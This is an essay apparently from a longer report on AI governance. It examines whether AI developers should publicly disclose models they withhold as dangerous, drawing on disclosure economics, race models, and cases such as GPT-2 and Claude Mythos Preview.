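Suppose a developer trains a model, finds in testing that it could help someone cause an epidemic, and deletes every copy. Nobody has used it for anything except the tests. Should the developer still tell the public?

The argument from internal risk mostly disappears once a developer deletes the model. METR points out that a company can end the risk of misuse by no longer using a model, but that theft remains a danger as long as the weights exist. Deletion removes the risk of theft too, although the data, code and expertise needed to make the model again may remain. People outside the company were at some risk while the model existed, so they may have a claim to be told about it, but that claim is weaker than a claim to know about a danger they still face.

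The argument for warning the public depends on how the model gained the ability. If the developer was scaling up ordinary methods, competitors will probably get the ability too, even though this model has been deleted. If it came from an unusual mistake in one training run, other developers need the warning more than the public does. In either case, the developer can no longer give defenders the kind of model access that made Glasswing effective. Few people can prepare for an engineered epidemic, so a confidential warning to health and security officials would provide most of the benefit.

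Accountability still calls for public disclosure. The developer did what a safety framework should require, but the case will be missing from its safety record unless it discloses it. However, deleting the model destroys the best evidence for the developer's account, and a company could invent such a model to appear highly capable and responsible. The developer should therefore keep the test records and, if it can do so safely, let an outside evaluator examine the model before deleting it.

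OpenAI's research prototype comes close to this case, but OpenAI reported only that it had encrypted the model, so some risk of theft remains. The Hugging Face break-in had also already affected outsiders. All three arguments support disclosing that model.

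## What a disclosure tells competitors and attackers

Rival developers and criminals can read a public warning as easily as the people who need it. Announcing a withheld model shows them something of what the company's models can do, whether or not the company intends this capability signalling. Rivals may also draw conclusions that go beyond the announcement, such as how far behind they are. This competitor inference is a large part of the case for silence. Anthropic already had this worry about its first Claude model in 2022.

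### Four things a disclosure can give away

A disclosure can reveal that an ability is achievable, how strong the model is, how its developer built it, and when a product may come out. A developer can often reveal one of these without the others.

Warning the public about a model's ability, such as finding unknown flaws in operating systems, inevitably reveals that the ability is achievable. This may be valuable news to a rival that was unsure whether to spend months of computing time on the same goal, but almost worthless to one that has seen similar results in its own tests.

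A developer can describe a model's capabilities in more or less detail. Anthropic published detailed test scores for Mythos Preview, but it could have said only that the model was much better at hacking than any model on sale. A vague statement helps competitors less but is harder for outsiders to check.

How a model was built is usually the most damaging detail to reveal and the easiest to leave out. A bank that needs to repair its software, for example, doesn't need to know it. Anthropic's long system card for Mythos Preview describes the training data in one sentence, as a proprietary mix of public, private and computer-generated text.

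Occasionally, though, the method is part of the safety evidence. Anthropic had to judge whether AI was already speeding up the company's research, and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human researchers. In a passage of the card quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the company called one research advance its most direct evidence for this and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive, though it shared more of them with external reviewers.

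Even if a developer leaves out when a product may come from its notice about a withheld model, rivals can sometimes work out the timing from other details. Charnock and colleagues warn that information about a model's family, or about how a company divides its computing power, could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before release. Timing is harder to leave out when a developer discloses a training pause, because saying that a run has stopped or restarted reveals something about the schedule.

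### What a rival should conclude from an announcement

Suppose a rival gives a 30% chance that some ability is reachable within a year. Another company then announces a model that has it. The rival considers such an announcement 90% likely if the ability is reachable and 10% likely if it is not, since companies exaggerate and tests can mislead. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the rival's new belief:

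(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

If leaks had already raised the rival's belief to 75%, the same announcement would raise it to 96%:

(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10) = 0.675 / 0.70 ≈ 96%

The announcement is equally strong evidence in both cases, multiplying the odds by nine, but it shifts the rival's estimate by 49 percentage points in the first case and only 21 in the second. A developer therefore usually gives away less by confirming something rivals already suspect, and gains less by keeping it secret.

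There are exceptions, because an announcement matters only if it changes the rival's plans. A rival that starts a project once it is 60% sure would start because of the announcement in the first case, but because of the leaks in the second. If the project is so expensive that the rival wants to be 90% sure, only the announcement that follows the leaks would make it act. The calculation also assumes that the announcement is new evidence. If the leak was a draft of the announcement, the rival was already expecting the announcement and should hardly change its mind when it appears.

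Rivals can learn from silence too. With the same numbers, a rival that expected an announcement and heard nothing would lower its belief that the ability is reachable from 30% to under 5%. At present, silence is much less informative, because developers announce few of the models they withhold. If an announcement were 20% likely when the ability is reachable and 2% likely when it is not, hearing nothing would lower the rival's belief only to 26%. A strict reporting rule would make silence more informative, so a company with nothing to report would still reveal information to its rivals.

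### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A rival's belief matters for safety if it leads the rival to rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this could happen. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. When µ is large, skill matters more for winning than cutting corners does.

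The teams also differ from the public in how much they mind losing. The model measures this as enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
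|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Disclosure moves the teams from knowing only their own skill (the second-last column) to knowing each other's (the last column). Between bitter rivals, this never helps and often makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows only its own skill takes big risks only if that skill is low, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both can see each other's skill, the leader cuts corners whenever the other is close behind, which happens more often than both being weak. But when the rivalry is milder and skill matters less, disclosure lowers the risk of disaster from 56% to 42%, partly because a leader who can see that it is well ahead has no reason to hurry.

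In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning if m is 2, and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

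Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when both states' abilities are public, the states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn they are close. In the example they plot, disclosure lowers the risk when m, which measures how much a small lead helps a state win, is below about 6, and raises it above that. When m is low, neither side gains much by being reckless.

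Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two Cold War races. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was behind in a close race, and it hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted without proof. The US Air Force privately believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that build-up. These examples were chosen to illustrate the model and do not test it, but the second shows how rivals who lack facts may race against an imagined threat.

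People disagree about how decisive a small lead in AI would be. So far, several companies have sold competing models, and none has won outright by being a few months ahead, which suggests that disclosure should do little harm. But if a company believes the first developer to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead, a rival's disclosure could make it hurry. The competitive case against disclosure therefore depends heavily on whether companies believe this.

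### Warnings that are true and still speed up a rival

In both race models, a team's skill is either public or private from the start. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) instead models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and chooses whether to publish it. Publishing would let defenders reduce the chance of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory. The warning contains nothing about the laboratory's progress, but a rival knows that advanced laboratories find such dangers more often. The rival then has less reason to rush, because the danger is confirmed, but more reason to catch up, because the laboratory is more likely to be advanced.

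A laboratory with a real lead loses the most if a rival speeds up, so it is less likely than others to publish a warning when it finds a danger. The rival takes this into account and infers less progress from each warning. In Ding's worked example, advanced laboratories make up 70% of those that find a danger but only 60% of those that publish a warning. The rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings, but the warnings still make an accident slightly less likely overall.

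If publication were compulsory, leaders could not stay silent. In the example, a report would then leave the rival 70% sure that its competitor was ahead, and the rival would always speed up. By Ding's formula, the chance of an accident would be 0.2 percentage points higher than with no warnings at all. This result depends on Ding's numbers, in which a rival's rush adds four percentage points of accident risk and a warning removes only three. If a warning removed more risk than a rush added, compulsory publication would make everyone safer.

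Ding also finds that a confidential channel to defenders, offered alongside public warnings, would cut the rival's reaction to each public warning from 61% to 8% and let more laboratories report what they had found. But Ding assumes in the model that confidential reports never leak.

Experiments with people provide some support for the worry behind these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced by choosing between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. A company can also learn that it is behind from a rival's product launch, so competition in general creates this risk as much as disclosure does.

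### What imitators gained from GPT-2 and GPT-3

Before GPT-2's full release, some groups told OpenAI they had replicated it without the withheld files. They had learned from OpenAI's paper that the approach worked, how well it worked and roughly how to do it, which was enough to replicate the model.

It is less clear what would have happened if OpenAI had said nothing. Other developers were building larger language models by the end of that year anyway, so some of these groups might have built something similar a little later. The replications show that once an approach is public, others can soon reproduce the model's abilities even if its files are withheld, but not how much the announcement sped anyone up.

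GPT-3 was OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Its published training settings cut the computing cost of a replica by about 8%, with a likely range of 1% to 20%, according to rough estimates based on case studies of nine similar models. That saved about $440,000, though the figure could have been as low as $68,000 or as high as $1.6 million. EleutherAI, a research group whose members mostly worked part-time, copied many of GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to search for its own. This probably saved it about two weeks on a project that took more than a year.

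The same case studies estimate that access to GPT-3's training code, which OpenAI kept private, would have saved EleutherAI about two months but Meta only about two weeks. If so, technical details help developers with few staff more than the well-funded companies most able to race. Even though GPT-3's settings were public, comparable open models took more than two years to appear.

These figures are all one researcher's estimates, some with wide ranges. They also leave out the value of knowing that GPT-3 worked at all. EleutherAI and Meta both set out to replicate GPT-3, so they got their goal from its disclosure, as well as some of the settings.

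### How rivals responded to Mythos Preview

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described it as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. OpenAI cannot have trained a new leading model in a week, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reports that it had adapted an existing model, GPT-5.4, to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. OpenAI offered the model through an access programme that dated from February.

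OpenAI may still have hurried the announcement or the adaptation. Ding points out that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's schedule.

A stronger rival, GPT-5.5, followed in late April. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both companies' models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no model had completed before Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

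Anthropic had expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in less than three weeks. OpenAI must have done most of the work before Anthropic's announcement, so the announcement cannot explain how it caught up. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI was finding "similar results to Anthropic" with its own coding model. OpenAI was probably like the rival in the Bayes example that was already confident, except that its confidence came from its own tests rather than leaks.

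Less advanced developers may have learned more from Anthropic's announcement. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best models with openly available weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The developers of these open models had less evidence of their own in April, but no public record shows that the news about Mythos Preview changed their plans.

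### A rumour that started a project the same day

The best-documented case of a rival reacting to news of progress comes from mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. That day it started running a new internal model on all the problems still open. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

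OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The rumour was partly wrong, because the pair had solved a version of a related problem, not Navier–Stokes itself. A vague and inaccurate report that a result was reachable had been enough to start a large project.

OpenAI wrote that, besides the rumour, its new model's rapid improvement had inspired the effort, and it concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after its own agents had solved a related problem. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that the company had adopted the pair's method, but OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of their work. If Buckmaster is right, the case is evidence that competitors can benefit from a leaked method as well as from leaked news of a success.

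OpenAI was also redirecting a model it already had. Starting a new training run would be slower and much more expensive, and a rumour might not be enough to justify it. The episode shows that news can make a rival hurry, but it isn't evidence that the rival becomes careless, since OpenAI said it kept its usual safeguards throughout.

### What attackers could learn

If a developer announces that it has a model more powerful than anything on sale, thieves could use the announcement to decide which company to steal from. This matters most for thieves who know little about the industry. The groups best able to steal from a well-defended company, such as foreign intelligence services, probably already assume that leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell.

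A developer can announce that a model exists without saying where it is stored, which employees can access it or how its safeguards work. The risk of theft is therefore a better reason to keep those security details confidential than to hide the model's existence.

The second danger is that describing what a withheld model can do will give people ideas for using models they already have. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available and linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. A criminal who read about Mythos Preview could have tried to find vulnerabilities with another model.

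However, criminals already had the idea of hacking before Anthropic's disclosure, and OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI notes that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. Disclosure is more dangerous when the harmful idea is not obvious. If a model has found an unexpected way to make a dangerous pathogen, its developer can tell the public that the model poses a serious biological risk without revealing which pathogen or what is new about the method. Anthropic did something similar for hacking when it announced what Mythos Preview could do but sent the details of unpatched flaws to the people who maintained the software.

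### How much silence would protect

Staying silent hides less from rivals than it seems to, because they have other ways of finding out. OpenAI heard about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before they published anything, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios about their companies' unreleased models. A rival developer with friends across the industry may hear of a leak within days, but a hospital's security team probably won't. If a secret is going to leak anyway, staying silent can leave the public less informed than the competitors the developer wanted to keep it from.

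An official disclosure is more useful to rivals than a rumour because they can rely on it more. This can improve safety when the rumour exaggerates, as Soviet boasts about missiles did. It reduces safety when the disclosure confirms a rumour that rivals had dismissed.

Employees who move to a rival also take knowledge with them. Even if they leave every document behind, they remember which approaches worked, so rivals can learn about methods, which a sensible disclosure would leave out. How much rivals learn depends on who moves and when, so staff turnover weakens the case for keeping a model's existence secret, but publishing how the model was built could still do harm.

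Companies also reveal their models' abilities through the results they publish. OpenAI announced that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof was "significantly more capable" than Astra, that training had begun on 28 August, and that the model was still improving. Rivals learned from this that such a model was possible and roughly how strong it was. A company that has volunteered this much about an unfinished model will struggle to argue that a few sentences in a risk report would reveal too much. But this argument applies only to models with results to show. A model that a developer quietly shelved after a bad safety test may have left no public trace.

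Selling a model also gives away much more than announcing one. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, rivals identify the advances in a leading model after its launch, reverse-engineer them and build them into their own models. They can also train their models on the leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Rivals who have only read about a withheld model can do neither. Developers accept this larger loss whenever they release a product, but they earn revenue in return, whereas disclosing a withheld model may earn them nothing.

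Delay works best for information that soon loses its value, such as the start of a training run. Charnock and colleagues would also delay details of a model's family. If a rival is four months behind, a four-month delay would give it time to reach the same ability before it read the announcement. The delay would also leave defenders four fewer months to prepare, so it suits commercial details better than warnings.

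Redaction is most useful for protecting methods. It cannot keep a rival from learning that a dangerous ability is possible, because a report has to mention the ability in order to warn people about it. Anthropic asks the internal and external reviewers of its risk reports to comment on whether its redactions are appropriate, which makes it harder to hide an embarrassing fact by calling it commercially sensitive.

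## When developers choose to disclose, and how far to believe them

Developers have supplied most of what the public knows about withheld models, and a company that is allowed to leave out trade secrets can also leave out whatever makes it look bad. Economists have studied since the 1980s how outsiders should interpret such omissions. An early result was that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by keeping quiet because everyone will assume the worst.

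### Why silence should give a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this result with a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie, because a buyer can open the box and check. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume that the box is empty, so the seller does best by stating the true number. The economist Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

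Suppose AI developers have safety records that score from 0 to 100, with every score equally common. Each developer wants outsiders to think its score is high. If all developers keep quiet, outsiders assume each has the average score, 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing its score. The remaining developers average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average among those still silent falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

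If AI companies behaved like this, they would report withheld models without a law requiring it. But unravelling happens only if disclosure has no downside for the company and outsiders can check what it says, know that it has something to disclose, and draw the right conclusion when it says nothing.

### When speaking is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the help it gives to rivals. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, goes through the model. Suppose that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 20 points. It will publish only if its score minus 20 is higher than the score that outsiders would otherwise assume. If every developer below some threshold T keeps quiet, outsiders assume the average of that group, which is T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

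T − 20 = T/2

The threshold is therefore 40, and outsiders assume that a silent developer scores 20. A developer with a score of 39 would end up with 19 by publishing and 20 by staying silent, so it stays silent. Outsiders are right on average about the silent developers, but they cannot tell one that scores 39 from one that scores 2. In this example the threshold is always twice the cost, and once the cost reaches 50, nobody publishes.

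Verrecchia's model can also explain delayed disclosure. In a presentation on the paper, Zhu points out that the cost of disclosing may shrink with time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure. This fits the case of Anthropic's first Claude model. The company explained its decision to hold the model back only after competitors had nearly caught up and the explanation could help them little.

### When there may be nothing to tell

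In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not reduce their firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has any news.

Suppose that half of the developers have no safety score, perhaps because they never ran the tests, and cannot prove that they have none. An outsider who hears nothing may be dealing with one of these developers, which would have scored 50 on average, or with one that is hiding a bad result. The outsider has to assume something in between, which is better than the worst developers deserve. If a share p of developers have nothing to tell, the others keep quiet whenever their score is below

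100 × √p / (1 + √p)

and outsiders assume that same score when they hear nothing.

| Share of developers with nothing to tell | Score below which the others keep quiet |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 49 |

Even a little doubt about whether developers have anything to disclose lets many of them withhold bad results. If only one developer in ten has nothing to disclose, almost a quarter of the others can stay silent.

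Dye's model closely fits the case of withheld AI models. Outsiders usually don't know whether a company has shelved a dangerous model, and a company that has never trained one would struggle to prove it. Regular risk reports like Anthropic's reduce this doubt somewhat, because readers learn more from a report that mentions no new withheld model than from no report, provided they trust it to be complete. An evaluator with an employee's access could help by confirming that nothing is missing.

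Neither theory explains everything companies do. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these theories predict, possibly to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have likewise volunteered some unflattering facts, such as the flaws in Anthropic's training environments. A withheld model is also hard to classify as good or bad news, because the same announcement can impress an investor and alarm a regulator. A company's choice whether to disclose therefore depends on which of them it has in mind.

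### Whether people really distrust silence

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the theory on 324 people, mostly undergraduates, who played a game 45 times. In each round, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a second player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, senders should reveal every number except 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever the sender says nothing.

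Senders revealed a 4 or a 5 about 95% of the time, but a 2 less than half the time. They were right to hide a 2, because receivers guessed higher than that. When players got no feedback between rounds, receivers guessed 2.2 to 2.3 on average, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.7 to 1.8. Receivers understood that senders hid their 1s, but underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3. Raising the stakes tenfold did not noticeably reduce the receivers' losses as a share of what they could have earned.

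Feedback helped a third group of players, who learned the true number after every round. By the last 15 rounds, their average guess was 1.50, against a true average of 1.46. Near the end, some players also saw general statistics on how often senders had revealed each number, but these made no clear difference.

People who judge AI developers are mostly like the players without feedback, because they rarely find out what a silent company was hiding. They also have a harder task, since every receiver knew that the sender had a number, whereas the public often cannot tell whether a withheld model exists. Rivals and professional investors are probably more suspicious than students playing for about $27, and the students' error was only half a point on a five-point scale. But the mistake also occurs outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite research which found that film studios tend to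 keep their weaker films from critics until release, and that audiences do not fully account for this when judging those films.

### "Too dangerous to release" as advertising

Critics of AI companies often complain that developers talk about withheld models too eagerly. Calling a product too powerful to sell is a good way to make people want it. Saying that a model is too dangerous to release is also hard to disprove, because "too dangerous" is vague. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague.

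According to the technology site The Decoder, some AI researchers considered OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a wise precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Claude Mythos Preview revived the argument. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". Marcus was harsher, writing in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the April announcement and that two months later the company "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who would pay.

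The training pauses of 2026 drew a milder version of the charge. Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic announced the pauses while both were reportedly preparing to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations. The companies seemed to be competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

Marcus's timeline is as consistent with an honest delay as with a stunt. A company that needed safeguards would also have released the model once it had them, and the version Anthropic put on general sale passed some hacking requests to a weaker model. Marcus added that the world had not ended, but we would expect that whether the danger was imaginary or the precautions worked.

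Anthropic's own explanation was also more restrained than the slogan. Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, suspected "carefully crafted hype", but in the system card Trent quoted, Anthropic attributed the decision only to a "large increase in capabilities". There was also more evidence than in 2019. The Decoder compared the two cases and pointed to thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview had found in operating systems and browsers. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and would also restrict it to a small set of companies. OpenAI's plan makes it less likely that Anthropic had invented the danger, although two companies can share a marketing idea.

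The best-known defence of OpenAI's August pause came from Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom. He told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that even more of its researchers would leave without a pause. Several senior people who had worked on safety had recently left. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also thought the pause was a good sign, because a company should give itself enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

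Anthropic openly uses its reputation for safety to recruit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some recruits name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

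If Amodei is right, developers who advertise their caution can make competitors more cautious. A disclosure can therefore be sincere and true even if it is also good publicity. Asking what evidence would distinguish a sincere warning from an empty one is more useful than asking whether the developer benefits from the publicity.

### Costly acts and cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. An action is more convincing if it would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. Grossman describes a model by Michael Spence in which makers of good products offer larger warranties. A warranty costs them less because fewer of their products break.

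For a withheld model, the nearest equivalent is the revenue the company gives up. Outside checks and details that could be proven false also help.

| Decision | What it cost the developer | Outside checks | Details that could be proved false |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | No sales, since it had no product | Research partners studied the model and others replicated it | Sample outputs and smaller versions |
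| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Nine weeks of general sales | A UK government institute tested it, and software maintainers confirmed flaws | Test scores and, later, a public list of flaws |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Delays of unknown value | None of the pause itself | Its length, but not the models involved |
| Anthropic delays its next pre-training run | Unknown | None reported | The earliest starting date |

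Mythos Preview does best on all three tests. Even so, the revenue Anthropic gave up is hard to estimate, because a company without enough computing power to serve everyone would lose less by turning customers away. Publicity may also have made up for some of the lost revenue. But Anthropic published figures that let critics dispute how useful the model had been, and a company that only wanted attention would have been wiser to stay vague.

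The pauses are harder to judge. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reports OpenAI's statement that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitored. If that is right, the monitoring is expensive and few customers would notice it, so it is an inefficient way to advertise, but the figure comes from OpenAI itself. Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

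Sacrificing revenue is evidence that a company believes its own warnings, but it could still be mistaken about the danger. Only outside checks and precise claims help establish whether the danger is real. A hospital deciding whether to prepare for better hacking tools can largely ignore Anthropic's motives if independent testers have found the same ability. Motives matter more when nobody outside the company can examine the model, as with most training pauses.

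### How a duty to report could backfire

Since voluntary disclosure leaves such gaps, the obvious remedy is mandatory reporting. The classic objection is that a company that must report whatever it finds may decide not to look. Polinsky and Shavell worked out when this happens in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010).

In the earlier example, half of the developers have tested their safety. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests can publish a good score and hide a bad one. Outsiders will credit it with about 59 points on average, compared with 41 for a developer that has not tested, so testing improves its reputation by 17 or 18 points. If the law instead requires developers to publish every score, and they obey, a developer that tests will get 50 on average. So will one that doesn't test, because outsiders know it isn't hiding a bad score. Testing then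 no longer improves a developer's reputation on average, so the developer has no reputational reason to pay for a test.

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, testing keeps some of its value under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because a duty lets the public see everything firms know but leads firms to learn less.

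Other research on sales reaches mixed conclusions about mandatory disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable, because sellers who may stay silent spend too much on acquiring information. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* later showed that this requirement is not ideal if sellers already know more than buyers at the outset, and that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. A developer nearly always knows more about its model than anyone else, so the later result is more relevant here. But all of this work is about things for sale, and the people a withheld model might harm are not deciding whether to buy it.

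Developers also have reasons to test that are unrelated to their reputation. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before wide internal use because it worried about damage to its own systems, and a reporting duty would not have removed that worry. The incentive to avoid testing is probably strongest for a model the company has almost decided to shelve, since it has little other reason to test it.

One solution is to require tests as well as reports. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do that. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Fixed tests would be an even bigger problem for AI, because new models quickly make them outdated. A rule could instead require testing before wide internal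 use and let independent evaluators choose some of the tests. Drug companies already have to run trials to get approval to sell a drug, but an AI developer that keeps its model in-house needs no such approval.

Polinsky and Shavell also consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who know they will get full compensation don't need to know the risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. This works less well for AI, because a disaster could cost more than any company can pay. Amodei favours liability only for companies that fail to take reasonable care, and Polinsky and Shavell find that this kind of liability does not solve the original problem.

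If the law required developers to report every decision to withhold a model, managers could also evade it by repeatedly postponing the launch without ever recording a cancellation. Requiring regular reports on every powerful model in use would make this pointless, because the developer would have to report the model whatever it had decided.

The most harmful way for a company to respond to a disclosure rule would be to avoid pausing. A rule that requires a report whenever a company stops training over a risk gives companies a slight incentive to carry on. It would be better to require a report on the alarming finding itself, whether or not the company paused. A company that had carried on would then look worse. OpenAI's announcement that Astra might have critical hacking abilities was a report of this kind, since readers could learn of the danger from it whether or not OpenAI paused. But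 a duty to report findings gives companies another reason not to look for them, so it needs to come with a duty to test.

Heavier penalties may not increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that sellers may disclose less often when damages for hiding information rise or when buyers are more likely to catch them. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who says nothing. A fine paid to the government would not reassure buyers this way, so the result may not apply to such fines.

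Lawmakers could also protect companies that report, for instance by promising not to punish them merely for disclosing a problem. This would remove one reason for hiding bad news without making the public much less safe, provided companies remained responsible for any harm they caused. It would not protect them from bad publicity or a falling share price. Protecting employees who report might be more effective, because it would make it riskier for managers to leave a finding out of the records.

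### Investors

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, even though American share indexes had hit seven-month lows.

A listed company's share price shows immediately and publicly how much bad news costs it. Heath wrote in August that it was hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if OpenAI had been listed when it announced its pause. Freedman also expected market pressure to help determine how long and how thorough such efforts would be. Managers who expect the price to fall have a reason to avoid a pause, or to describe it as routine maintenance. Employees who own shares may feel the same way, and employees have been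 an important source of information about unreleased models.

Investors can also reward disclosure, but mainly when it is flattering. News of an unreleased model far ahead of a company's products suggests future sales, while news that the company cannot control it suggests delays and lawsuits. A listed developer therefore has an incentive to publicise what its withheld models can do and say little about how they behave. Both leading companies arguably did this with their mathematical results while still privately held.

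Anthropic announced the delay to its next pre-training run less than two weeks after listing on the stock market, so being publicly traded has not stopped it from disclosing a delay. This is only one case, and an unusually easy one, because nothing had gone wrong and Anthropic could present the delay as prudence. A better test will come when a listed developer has to stop a run because of something alarming that nobody outside the company has noticed.

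Securities law limits how much a listed company can hide from investors, but *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) found that firms disclose less good news when they risk being sued for hiding bad news. Investors treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so a firm has less need to reassure them. Marinovic and Varas still think stricter rules can be an efficient way to inform investors, particularly when disclosure would reveal commercial secrets. For AI developers, the danger is that investors will take silence as reassurance about risks the law does not require a company to mention.

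## What laws and company policies already require

California, New York and the European Union do not require AI developers to tell the public when they withhold a model. Their laws require public reports when a developer releases a model, and most of the information they require about unreleased models goes to officials in confidence. Securities law can require a listed company to disclose information about any part of its business, but only if that information matters to investors.

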